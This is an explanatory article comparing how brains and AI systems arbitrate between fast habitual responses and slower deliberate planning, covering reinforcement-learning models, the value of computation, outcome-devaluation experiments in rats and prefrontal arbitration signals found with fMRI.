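# How brains and AI systems choose between fast and deliberate processing

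## What does it mean to choose between a fast and a deliberate process?

Arbitration determines which of several processes controls a response, or how much computation the response gets. Neuroscientists study it in people and animals, which can act from habit or by planning. Engineers build it into AI systems that can answer a question immediately or work through it first. Careful processing often gives a better answer but takes more time and effort, so both brains and AI systems need a mechanism to determine when the extra work is worthwhile. Any such mechanism is called an arbitrator, whether it is a brain circuit, a numerical threshold, a learned policy or a separate model.

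Kool, Cushman and Gershman introduce the problem in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* with the journey home from work. A commuter who has taken the same route many times can follow it with almost no thought. One day the commuter's partner asks for toilet paper, and the shop is not on the usual route. The commuter must then suppress the habit, remember the errand and plan another way home. People who arrive without the toilet paper usually knew about the errand, knew where the shop was and were able to plan the detour. They failed at arbitration, the choice between habit and planning, because they followed the habit when they should have planned.

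An AI assistant faces a similar problem when one user asks for 17 plus 25 and another asks for the proof of a difficult theorem. It can answer "42" immediately, and pages of working would add delay and expense without improving the answer. An immediate response will probably fail on the proof. Both requests arrive as plain text, with no label for how much work each one needs.

### What the two processes compute

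Fast processing retrieves a response, or something close to one, that earlier learning has stored. Deliberate processing builds a response through intermediate steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The two differ in their computation and in how much time, energy, money and working memory they use. The distinction does not depend on whether either process is conscious.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has exact versions of both. The habitual route home corresponds to model-free control. A model-free system keeps a stored value for each action in each situation, which summarises the reward that has followed that action in the past, and it favours the action with the highest value. It does not predict what in particular will happen. It learns from prediction error, the difference between what the system expected and what happened. In the simplest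 case the rule is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

Suppose the usual route has a stored value of 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the evening is worth only 6 because of the missing toilet paper, the prediction error is −4 and the stored value falls to 9.6, so the habit barely weakens. Updating stored values this way takes little computation, but it makes model-free control inflexible, because the system has to relearn its values through experience after the task changes.

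Model-based control uses a learned model of the environment, much like a map, and chooses by simulating where each action would lead. If a road closes, the commuter changes one entry in the map, and every plan that used the road changes with it. However, simulating routes takes longer than looking up a value. Kool and colleagues describe a trade-off in which model-based methods need more time to decide than model-free methods but fewer examples to learn from, provided that the model itself is easy to learn. A model-based system also makes prediction errors, for instance when a street leads somewhere the map did not show. An arbitrator can use each system's recent errors to estimate its reliability, meaning how accurate its predictions are.

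The contrast is looser in language models. These models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one, so a model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer can use more computation. In a thinking mode, the model writes out these steps. Many products also have a reasoning-effort setting that influences how many tokens the model spends on them. Neither thinking mode nor answering directly is model-free or model-based in the technical sense, because a model may think without simulating anything and may draw on a great deal of stored knowledge about how the world works when it answers quickly.

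In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) measured how much written reasoning improves accuracy. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to answer questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic either directly or after reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy, on a rescaled measure, from 45.8% to 56.4% and used about 254 tokens a question. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B used about 262 tokens a question, but its accuracy went from 33.5% to 34.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Written reasoning helped mainly on mathematics and logic. Developers had not trained either model to produce long reasoning, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current systems, but arbitration is useful because the gain varies across tasks.

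The fast process is also not always less accurate. In a common laboratory task, participants make a first choice that usually leads to one of two places, then a second choice that may earn money. Kool and colleagues report that among 197 participants, the degree of model-based control did not correlate significantly with the reward earned (r = 0.10). They attribute this partly to planners' poor estimates of the rewards at the second step. Errors in a model carry over into the plans made with it, so the commuter with an out-of-date map may do worse by planning than by following habit.

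Readers may know the two processes as "System 1" and "System 2". According to the forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the terms and Daniel Kahneman popularised them, but Stanovich and others have since stopped using them. The terms are loose because each bundles several properties. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object that theorists have never shown that mental processes divide into one type that is intentional, conscious and inefficient and another that is the opposite on every count. Leading dual-process theorists, including Pennycook and De Neys, replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018). Arbitration does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it requires only two or more ways of producing a response that differ in the time or effort they take.

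### The value of computation

If computation takes time or energy, an agent can treat thinking as one more thing to decide about. This is called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. James Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed in 1968 that an agent could choose its computations by how much they would improve its decisions, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the proposal into working programs for games, which they describe in their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*.

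Its central quantity is the value of computation: the expected improvement in a decision from further computation, minus the cost of that computation. In symbols, following the version in De Sabbata and colleagues:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | b′) − maxₐ EU(a | b) ] − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, c is a computation it could perform, and b′ is what it would believe afterwards. EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under beliefs b, and "maxₐ" selects the best available action. The outer E averages over the computation's possible results, since the agent cannot know the result in advance. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, repeats, and acts once no computation has a positive value.

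Invented numbers can illustrate the commuter's choice. The usual route is worth 6. The route past the shop is worth 8 if the shop is open and 2 if it is closed. Before thinking, the commuter considers both equally likely, so that route is worth 5 on average and the commuter would take the usual one. If the commuter first works out whether the shop is open, half the time they will switch and get 8, and half the time they will stay with the usual route and get 6, for an average of 7. Thinking therefore improves the average outcome by 1. If the time and effort it takes amount to a loss of 0.4, thinking has a net value of 0.6 and the commuter should do it. If the loss is 1.5, the commuter should take the usual route without working out the opening hours.

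Now suppose the shop route is worth 5 at best. The commuter may still be unsure about the opening hours, but no answer would change the route, so finding out has no benefit. Continuing his work with Wefald, Russell (1990) uses this property in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* to prune a search in the board game Othello. His program skips any position whose value could not change the choice of move. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead and scored positions the same way, and it examined about 76,000 positions, compared with the other program's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but a sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

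The formula above is limited because it accounts for only one computation at a time. Suppose the shop route is worth 8 if the shop is open and has toilet paper in stock, each with even odds, and 2 otherwise. Good news about either the opening hours or the stock raises the route's expected worth only to 5, still below 6, so neither check has any benefit alone. Together they have a benefit of 0.5, because in one case out of four they reveal a route worth 8. An agent that looks one step ahead performs neither check. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends computing, the best possible policy computes too, but the one-step rule often stops too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a fuller definition, which counts the benefit of a computation followed by the best possible continuation, minus the cost of the whole sequence. This definition is correct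 but much harder to calculate. Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption untenable in general, yet their Othello program still beat the standard search.

Hay and colleagues show that the average number of computations under the best policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first commuter example, perfect information is worth 1 and each step costs 0.1, so the best policy averages at most ten steps. It can take more than ten on a single occasion, because when the evidence keeps returning to even, another step can still be worth taking, however many the agent has already taken.

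In this theory, computations change only the agent's beliefs, an assumption that fits a chess program better than an AI agent that operates software. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same weighing of benefits against drawbacks to agents that use graphical interfaces, and points out that gathering information may mean acting on the environment. For such an agent, the drawbacks of "thinking" can include side effects.

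### Why the arbitrator has to be cheap

The value of computation is a standard for good arbitration, but an agent that calculated it exactly before every decision would use up the computation that arbitration is meant to save. To know how much a plan would improve its choice, the agent may have to make the plan. Arbitration is then another demanding computation, and a further arbitrator has to decide whether to run it, and so on without end (the regress problem).

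Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, formalizes this choice. At every step, an agent either acts on its current plan or idles while it improves the plan. A Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching, for example, can keep planning, but the storm gets closer while it does. Finding the best policy for when to think is itself a planning problem, in which each state combines a state of the world with a state of the planning program. Lin proves that this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than the original one, but solving it still takes appreciably more time, so the result is of little use to the rover. Just writing the larger problem down may require running the planner to the end, and by then there is no decision left about whether to keep planning. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, similarly conclude that choosing computations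 is often harder than the problem those computations were meant to solve.

Simple bookkeeping shows how much an arbitrator can afford. Let a fast answer cost F, a deliberate answer D and the arbitration itself A, and let p be the share of problems that go to deliberation. The average cost is A + (1 − p)F + pD. This is less than the cost of deliberating every time only if

A < (1 − p)(D − F)

With F = 1, D = 10 and three problems in ten going to deliberation, the arbitrator can use up to 6.3 units of resources per problem before it uses more than it saves. If nine in ten need deliberation, the limit falls to 0.9, so an arbitrator that uses more resources than a single fast answer uses more than it saves, even if it never makes a mistake.

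So practical arbitrators estimate the value of computation from signals that are easy to obtain. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest two that a brain might track. The average rate of reward in the environment approximates how much reward is lost by spending time thinking. Controllability, the difference between what a careful choice and a typical one would bring, approximates the benefit of thinking. An AI system might use the topic or length of a question. Any of these signals can mislead. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one short sentence, but its proof runs to more than a hundred pages.

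Another such signal is confidence, an estimate of the probability that an answer is right, made by the system itself or by another component. The obvious rule is to keep the fast answer when confidence is high and deliberate when it is low. How well this rule works depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If only 60 are correct, the system is overconfident, and an arbitrator with a threshold of 80% will accept twice as many errors among those answers as its designer expected.

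Calibration is not enough for arbitration, however. A system that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions need deliberation, because it is the same for easy and hard ones. Even a confidence score that distinguishes them measures only the chance of error, and arbitration also depends on whether deliberation would reduce that chance. A model asked for a stranger's birthday should have low confidence, but reasoning can't recover a fact it never learned.

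### Four distinctions among arbitrators

An arbitrator may select one process or blend several. In the uncertainty model of Daw, Niv and Dayan, the process with the less uncertain estimate controls the choice. In a later model by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, which Kool and colleagues also describe, reliability sets a weight w, and the brain chooses by the combined value w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value). Blending is easy when both processes produce numbers on the same scale. Language systems mostly select, because outputs such as two written proofs can't be averaged. Selecting and blending can be hard to distinguish from behaviour alone, because a person who plans on 60% of trials and follows habit on the rest may look, over a whole session, much like one who mixes the two on every trial.

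Systems also differ in when they make the choice. A router reads a query and selects the model or mode that will answer it before any attempt, as the router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 does. Other systems decide during the attempt. In early exit, a neural network returns an answer from an intermediate layer instead of running all its layers, and a reasoning model can stop reasoning at any point. A cascade decides after a first attempt. It tries a model that needs little compute and passes the query on if the answer looks unreliable. Later decisions draw on more evidence, but the system has already used compute to get it. In the bookkeeping above, a cascade uses F on every problem, which leaves at most (1 − p)D − F for its arbitrator, or zero when nine in ten problems are hard.

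Some arbitrators follow a fixed rule, for example "deliberate if confidence is below 80%", and others follow a learned policy. Anyone can read a fixed rule, but it does not adapt when the problems change. Learning offers one way around the regress, because the expensive part happens in advance. De Sabbata and colleagues had models write several chains of reasoning for each training question and scored each chain as follows:

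score = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × (number of tokens)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty per token. Like the value of computation, the score is the gain in the probability of the right answer minus a penalty for length. The models were then trained on the reasoning chains that scored above average for their question. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.5% with about 146 tokens per question, compared with 56.4% with 254 tokens when it was only prompted to reason. Computing the score requires the correct answer, which is available only during training, so a trained model never computes the value of its reasoning when a user asks something. Instead, it has learned to reason at length on questions that resemble those where longer reasoning scored well, and this tendency can be wrong on unfamiliar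 kinds of questions.

The last distinction is where the arbitrator is located. A router is a separate component, which engineers can test, replace or switch off without changing the models it routes to. In the models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained, the same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the decision to stop, and no single part of the network is the arbitrator. A person can also be the arbitrator, by switching on a thinking mode or choosing a reasoning effort before sending the question. The user then faces the regress problem, because they have to guess how hard a question is before seeing any attempt at it.

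## How could a brain tell which process to trust?

A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks the same as one that presses because it expects food and wants it. Psychologists needed a way to distinguish the two before they could study arbitration in animals. The usual test is outcome devaluation. After the animal has learned to work for a reward, the experimenter makes the reward less attractive and checks whether the animal keeps working.

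### Outcome devaluation

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical experiment. A hungry rat learns to press a lever, which delivers a food pellet to a tray called the magazine, and then to enter the magazine and take the pellet. Next, the experimenter devalues the pellets by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but the experimenter withholds the pellets. Otherwise, the rat could learn from them that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would weaken.

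The test provides no food, so a rat has a reason to press the lever less only if it combines two facts it already knows: pressing produces pellets, and pellets are no longer worth having. Model-based control can combine these facts, but model-free control can't because it stores a value for the lever with no record of what the reward was, so devaluing the pellets leaves that value unchanged. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it drops after devaluation and habitual if it continues.

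Rats show both patterns, depending on how much training they have had. After moderate training, they press much less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they press about as often as rats whose food kept its value. Adams reported this shift in 1982, and Holland found it again in 2004.

But more practice does not always produce a habit. When Holland's rats could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, both actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the food magazine, the last action before the food, also seems to stay goal-directed in rats that press the lever habitually. The evidence for this is weaker. Daw and colleagues rely on a 2003 experiment by Killcross and Coutureau, in which the effect was statistically significant only after the control animals were pooled with two groups that had brain lesions. A theory of arbitration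 therefore has to explain why practice makes pressing a single lever habitual but does not have that effect in these other cases.

### Two learners and their uncertainty

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs a model-based and a model-free learner in parallel, and that each action takes its value from whichever learner is more certain about it. Value here means the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward if the animal chooses well afterwards. For action a in situation s:

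Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over every situation that could follow. In a situation that ends the trial, the value is the probability of reward there. The model-based learner estimates the transition and reward probabilities from experience and calculates Q from this formula whenever it needs a value. Daw and colleagues call this tree search because the possible futures branch. The model-free learner instead stores an estimate of Q, which they call caching.

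Neither learner has the true value, so each one keeps a probability distribution over what the value might be. A narrow distribution means that the evidence points to a definite value, and a wide one means that many values remain plausible. The variance of the distribution measures its width, and Daw and colleagues use it as the measure of uncertainty. Their rule for arbitration is:

value of the action = mean of the model-based estimate, if its variance is smaller; otherwise the mean of the model-free estimate

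The animal then picks among the available actions at random, with higher odds for higher values. For each action, it uses the more certain estimate, even if that estimate is lower. If tree search estimates the lever's value at 0.3 with a small variance and the cache estimates it at 0.9 with a large one, the animal uses 0.3.

Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, which is different from risk. A lever that pays out half the time is risky, but a learner that knows the chance is exactly 50% has no uncertainty about the odds.

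The two learners become uncertain for different reasons. Caching makes poor use of data. Suppose every stored value starts at 0, the reward is worth 1, and each update moves a value halfway towards its target. On the first rewarded trial, the value of entering the magazine rises to 0.5. The value of pressing the lever stays at 0 because the rat updated it before reaching the food, when the stored magazine value was still 0. The lever's value rises to 0.25 on the second trial and 0.5 on the third. Information about the reward travels back one step per trial. A model-based learner that has seen the sequence once can immediately use the reward to revise the value of every action that leads to it.

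Tree search has a different weakness. Any realistic problem has too many branches to explore completely, so the search has to skip some, and its answer will be slightly off. Daw and colleagues represent this as noise that accumulates with every step of the search, whereas looking up a stored value adds no such noise.

Early in training, data are scarce, so tree search controls the rat's lever pressing because it uses data more efficiently. Later, data are plentiful and the cache's uncertainty falls close to that of tree search, but practice does not remove the search noise. Once that noise exceeds the remaining benefit of data efficiency, control passes to the cache and the lever pressing becomes a habit.

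One more assumption keeps the cache from taking over everywhere. Both learners allow for the possibility that the task will change, so old observations gradually lose their relevance, and uncertainty levels off above zero however long training lasts. That residual uncertainty is larger for the cache. The following invented variances show how the same rule can produce all four experimental results:

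| Training and action | Cache | Tree search: limited data | Tree search: noise | Tree search: total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, lever | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 | Tree search |
| Extensive, lever | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Cache |
| Extensive, magazine | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.007 | Tree search |
| Extensive, lever with two actions | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | Tree search |

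Entering the magazine is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever, so evaluating it takes one fewer search step and adds less noise. With two actions and two foods, the rat spreads its experience over more possibilities and has less recent evidence about each. This keeps the rat permanently in something like the early stage of training, when data efficiency matters most.

The full simulations by Daw and colleagues gave the same pattern. On average over 250 runs, the lever press became insensitive to devaluation after extensive training, while magazine entry stayed sensitive. In 1,000 runs of the two-action task, both kinds of action stayed sensitive.

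These simulations show that a single principle can produce the whole pattern, which a rule like "practice makes habits" cannot. They are weaker evidence that rats' brains compute variances, because Daw and colleagues were not trying to fit response rates closely and they assumed a search noise that nobody had measured in the animals. Without that noise, tree search would still give the more certain estimates in their simulations, and no habit would form.

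The theory makes testable predictions. Unexpected changes in the task should favour planning, since they make relevant data scarce, and a demanding mental task should favour habit. Daw and colleagues also reinterpret the puzzling finding that rats sometimes press less only if they have already tasted the food in its devalued state. The standard explanation is that the rat must learn the food's new value before it can plan with it. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food reduces the uncertainty of tree search enough for tree search to control behaviour. If so, rats with a disabled habit system should press less even without tasting the food, whereas on the standard account they would still need to taste it first.

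The rule also has a practical drawback, which Mehdi Keramati and colleagues later pointed out. Choosing the habit saves no effort, because the brain must already have run the tree search to compare the two variances.

### Estimating reliability from recent errors

A signal that takes less computation is how wrong each system has been lately. In *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) built a model of human learning that estimates each system's reliability from its recent prediction errors and gives the more reliable system more control. The arbitrator needs only a running record of how the predictions turned out, so it doesn't have to examine how either system reached them.

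The two systems predict different things, so they make different errors. The model-free system predicts reward, so its errors are reward prediction errors, like the commuter's −4 on the evening without toilet paper. At intermediate steps, the value of the next choice stands in for reward. The model-based system predicts which situation will come next. Weilun Ding, in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, gives the usual equations for its state prediction error:

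state prediction error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

new T(s, a, s′) = old T(s, a, s′) + η × state prediction error

Here s′ is the situation that followed, T is the probability the person had assigned to it, and η is a learning rate. The update multiplies the probabilities of the other situations by 1 − η, so the total stays at 1. Suppose a person assigns a probability of 0.60 to a certain picture appearing on a screen, and it appears. The state prediction error is 0.4. With η = 0.2, the estimate for that picture rises to 0.68 and the estimate for the alternative falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

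*Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024), which applies the model of Lee and colleagues to obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes how the arbitrator uses each system's prediction errors to estimate its reliability. For the model-free system, the arbitrator keeps a running estimate of the size of reward prediction errors, regardless of whether the surprise was good or bad. For the model-based system, it uses Bayesian inference over the history of state prediction errors. In both cases, small recent errors mean high reliability.

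Reliability then determines how quickly control moves between the systems. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, restate the equations. P_MB is the probability of model-based control:

change in P_MB = α × (1 − P_MB) − β × P_MB

α = A / (1 + exp(B × model-free reliability))

Control moves from the model-free to the model-based system at rate α and moves back at rate β. The equation for β has the same form but uses model-based reliability. A sets the maximum rate, and B sets how steeply the rate responds to reliability. Because higher reliability makes the exponential larger and the rate smaller, each system keeps control only while its own predictions are good. A person in this model turns to planning because habit's predictions have begun to fail, even if planning has become no more accurate.

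The example below uses invented numbers and simplifies reliability to 1 minus a running average of recent errors. After each trial, the average moves halfway to the latest error. Both averages and P_MB start at 0.5, and both rates use A = 1 and B = 3. The person's estimated probability of the usual transition stays at 0.9, so the usual transition gives a state prediction error of 0.1 and the rare one gives 0.9.

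| Trial | State error | Reward error (absolute) | Model-based reliability | Model-free reliability | α | β | P_MB afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

On the first two trials, the person ends up where they expected but the rewards are surprising, so control shifts towards planning. On the last two, the person ends up somewhere unexpected but the rewards are close to their stored values, so control shifts back. If the reliabilities stopped changing after trial 4, P_MB would keep falling until the two flows balanced, at α / (α + β), or about 0.26.

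P_MB is also the weight for combining the two systems' values. Suppose planning gives the left-hand option a value of 8, habit gives it 3, and both give the right-hand option 5.5. After trial 2, the combined value of the left-hand option is about 6.1, and the person will probably choose it. After trial 4, it is about 5.1, and the person will probably choose the right-hand option, although neither system's values have changed.

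Daw and colleagues' rule selects one learner instead of blending the two, and it can select different learners for different actions. Lee and colleagues' model uses the same weight for all actions and shifts it gradually, so one surprising trial seldom reverses the balance between the learners.

Judging reliability from prediction errors takes less computation, but it also loses some information. If a choice leads to either of two places with equal probability, even a person who knows the odds makes a state prediction error of 0.5 every time. With odds of 90% to 10%, the average error is only 0.18. Under the definition used by Daw and colleagues, a person who knows that the odds are exactly even has no uncertainty about them. Error-based reliability still gives that person a poor score, because it doesn't separate ignorance of the world from randomness in it. The mistake could be serious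 for someone comparing two lotteries with known odds, where calculation helps even though the outcomes will always be surprising.

### The task and the prefrontal signals

Lee and colleagues tested the model with a task in which people make two choices in a row to reach a coloured token worth money. During the session, the experimenters sometimes set a token of one colour as the goal, which favours planning because the value of a route then depends on the colour needed. They also switched the transition probabilities between 0.9/0.1 and 0.5/0.5. With even odds, a person who plans a route to a particular place gets there at most half the time, so giving up on planning does little harm.

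Participants did the task during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Lee and colleagues fit the model to each person's choices, calculated the reliability of both systems on every trial, and looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with that reliability. They found two such regions, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobes, and the frontopolar cortex, at the very front. Activity in these regions also followed the result of comparing the two systems' reliability.

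Lee and colleagues also report that the coupling between these prefrontal regions and the areas that carry model-free values fell as control became more model-based. They take this as a sign that the arbitrator works by adjusting the model-free system. If they are right, habit controls behaviour by default, and planning takes over when the prefrontal cortex suppresses habit.

Other groups have reported some of the same findings. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021) reports scans of 28 people in which state prediction errors appeared in the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors appeared in the ventral striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020), people weighed another person's advice against their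 own experience, and the arbitration signal overlapped with the prefrontal area that Lee and colleagues had identified. That area may therefore compare sources of information in general, not just habit and planning.

If a region's activity correlates with a calculated reliability, the region may be arbitrating, or its activity may reflect something that changes along with reliability, such as how confident the person feels. Changing the region's activity and observing the effect gives stronger evidence. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that opposite kinds of electrical stimulation to the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex shifted control in opposite directions.

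### When the problem gets harder

In the model of Lee and colleagues, control depends only on reliability, not on how difficult planning is. Kim and colleagues, including Lee and O'Doherty, therefore varied difficulty and uncertainty separately. Twenty-four adults did the task, 22 of them in the scanner. As before, they made two choices to reach a silver, red or blue token, and the transition probabilities were either 0.9/0.1 or 0.5/0.5. The first choice always had two options, while the second had two in the low-complexity condition and four in the high-complexity condition. The money value of each token changed at random on every trial, so the best route on one trial could be poor on the next.

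The participants first had 100 practice trials to explore, then about 400 trials in the scanner. The conditions switched every few trials. Nobody told them the transition probabilities, only that the rules might change.

In the model that best fitted people's choices, Kim and colleagues found that model-based control was higher with four options than with two, and lower when transitions were random. They had expected extra options to push people towards habit, because more options mean more work for a planner. When transitions were random, the extra options no longer produced the same shift towards planning. Kim and colleagues conclude that people plan harder when a problem becomes more complex but fall back on habit when it is both complex and unpredictable, because planning then improves their choices too little to justify the effort.

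The evidence for the separate effects of uncertainty and complexity is stronger than the evidence for their interaction. In the fitted amounts of model-based control, both separate effects had p-values below 0.0001, while the interaction had p = 0.039. These amounts are also model estimates that can't be observed directly. As a check, Kim and colleagues measured how often people chose as an ideal planner with full knowledge of the task would, and found a clear interaction there too (p < 0.0001). They doubled that score on four-option trials to correct for the lower chance of picking the best option by luck, so comparisons between two and four options depend partly on the correction.

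Reliability alone does not explain these results well. Adding options to the second choice does not change the transition probabilities, so a person who knows them makes state prediction errors of the same average size with two options or four. The model-based system's reliability therefore cannot explain the extra planning.

Having more options could shift control towards planning by making habit seem less reliable. With four options, a person tries each one less often, learns its value less well and may make larger reward prediction errors. Control would then move towards planning, much as it does in the two-action task with rats. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that complexity affects the model-free system in this way. However, the reliability-only model already includes any such effect, because its model-free learner has equally little experience of each option, and it still fitted people's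 choices less well than a model with a separate term for complexity.

The model with the separate term won a comparison of 117 versions. It changes one equation:

α = A × z / (1 + exp(B × model-free reliability))

Here z is 1 with two options and 2 with four, so complexity doubles the rate at which control moves from habit to planning and does not change the opposite rate. With invented rates of α = 0.2 and β = 0.2, P_MB settles at 0.50, and doubling α raises it to 0.67. If random transitions increase β to 0.8, the same doubling raises it only from 0.20 to 0.33. Complexity therefore has less effect when planning is unreliable. With reliability held fixed, complexity can never reduce planning in this equation. If people do plan less when a problem is both complex and random, the reduction has to come from larger prediction errors. Kim and colleagues describe the fitted values as showing that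 uncertainty "tends to nullify" the effect of complexity, which is a weaker claim than a reversal.

All 117 versions estimated reliability from prediction errors. The comparison is therefore evidence against recent errors being the only signal, but it doesn't show whether the variances used by Daw and colleagues would have done better. An option that a person has never tried produces no errors, but its estimated value has a large variance. Four rarely tried options could raise this uncertainty without changing the average error much.

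In most of the inferior lateral prefrontal locations where Kim and colleagues compared the two models, the reliability signal from the model with complexity also matched brain activity better than the signal from the reliability-only model. Activity there most closely tracked the reliability of whichever system was more reliable on that trial, and this signal was weaker when there were four options. The signal alone can't determine which system should take control, because a maximum of 0.8 could come from either habit or planning. The brain would also need the comparison that Lee and colleagues reported.

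Kim and colleagues changed conditions quickly so that the scanner could detect shifts in control, and they expect such shifts to be slower in ordinary life. Their model calculates model-based values on every trial, even when habit has most of the control, because they found no sign in people's choices that planning had stopped. They suspect that planning does stop eventually, since otherwise following a habit would save no effort.

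## When is deliberation worth its cost?

Under Daw and colleagues' rule, following a habit saves no planning time. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) presents a model that avoids this problem by deciding whether to plan using information the habit system already has. In this model, the brain plans only if the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the reward it could earn in the time planning takes.

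### The value of perfect information

The habit system in this model stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. A planner could replace that distribution with an exact value, but the exact value helps only if it changes the choice. This can happen in two ways. The action that looked best may turn out to be worse than the runner-up, or an action that looked inferior may turn out to be better than the favourite. If x is the true value of action a, the gain from learning it is:

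gain(a, x) = (mean of the runner-up) − x, if a is the favourite and x is below the runner-up's mean

gain(a, x) = x − (mean of the favourite), if a is not the favourite and x is above the favourite's mean

gain(a, x) = 0 in all other cases

The brain does not know x, so it averages the gain over the habit system's distribution for that action. The average is the value of perfect information, or VPI. It measures the benefit side of the value of computation, for a computation that always reveals the exact answer. The rule for arbitration is then:

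plan for action a if VPI(a) > R × τ

τ is the time it takes to plan for one action, and R is the average reward per unit of time, which the brain estimates from recent rewards. Their product is the reward lost while planning. If the value of perfect information (VPI) is smaller than this product, the brain uses the mean of the habit system's distribution. The brain applies this rule to each action separately, so it may compare a planned value for one action with a habitual value for another.

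Suppose habit values action A at 10 and action B at 9, and only A is uncertain, with a normal distribution. The average gain then has a simple formula, where d is the gap between the two means, σ is the standard deviation of A, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is its cumulative probability:

VPI(A) = σ × φ(d/σ) − d × Φ(−d/σ)

If planning takes half a second and the recent reward rate is 0.4 units per second, the agent gives up 0.2 units of reward by planning. The table also includes a case in which B is much worse than A.

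| Value of B | Standard deviation of A | Chance that A is worse than B | VPI of A | Plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.004 | No |

In the last row, A is as uncertain as in the first, but learning its true value would almost never change the choice. Daw and colleagues' rule depends only on how uncertain each system is about A, so the value of B does not affect it. If the reward rate rises to 1 per second, the cost of planning rises to 0.5, and habit controls the choice in all three cases.

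The arbitrator needs little time because its formula uses only means and variances that the habit system has already stored. Updating these values takes more computation, but in the model this happens after each choice, so it doesn't delay the choice. The updating would still use energy, which the rule leaves out. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a fuller version could include energy in the cost of planning.

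### Habits, reaction times and a planner that is never wrong

The rule reproduces the effect of training on responses to outcome devaluation. In simulations, Keramati and colleagues devalued the food after either 40 or 240 training trials. Early in training, the value distributions for the available actions were wide and overlapped, so planning was worthwhile. With practice, the distributions narrowed and moved apart, and the growing reward rate meant that time spent planning forfeited more reward. Planning stopped after almost 100 trials, so devaluation changed behaviour immediately at trial 40 but not at trial 240. Because the test provided no food, the average reward then fell towards zero and the stored values moved closer together, so planning resumed after a delay.

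Because planning takes time in this model, the model also predicts how quickly animals and people respond. Rats in a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and look from one arm to the other, and they do this less after extensive training. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people responded slowly while they were working out which response earned money, sped up once they knew, and slowed down again when the rule changed. Their movements took the same time throughout, which suggests that the delay came from deciding. The model fits less well when the number of options varies. Unpractised people's reaction times increase with the logarithm of that number, but the model predicts a linear increase.

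All of these results were known before Keramati and colleagues built their model. A new experiment could distinguish it from the model of Daw and colleagues. Keramati and colleagues predict that if two levers are available together and one leads to a much better food, pressing will eventually become habitual, because the rat no longer needs exact values to choose. They interpret the earlier model as predicting that pressing will stay goal-directed. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

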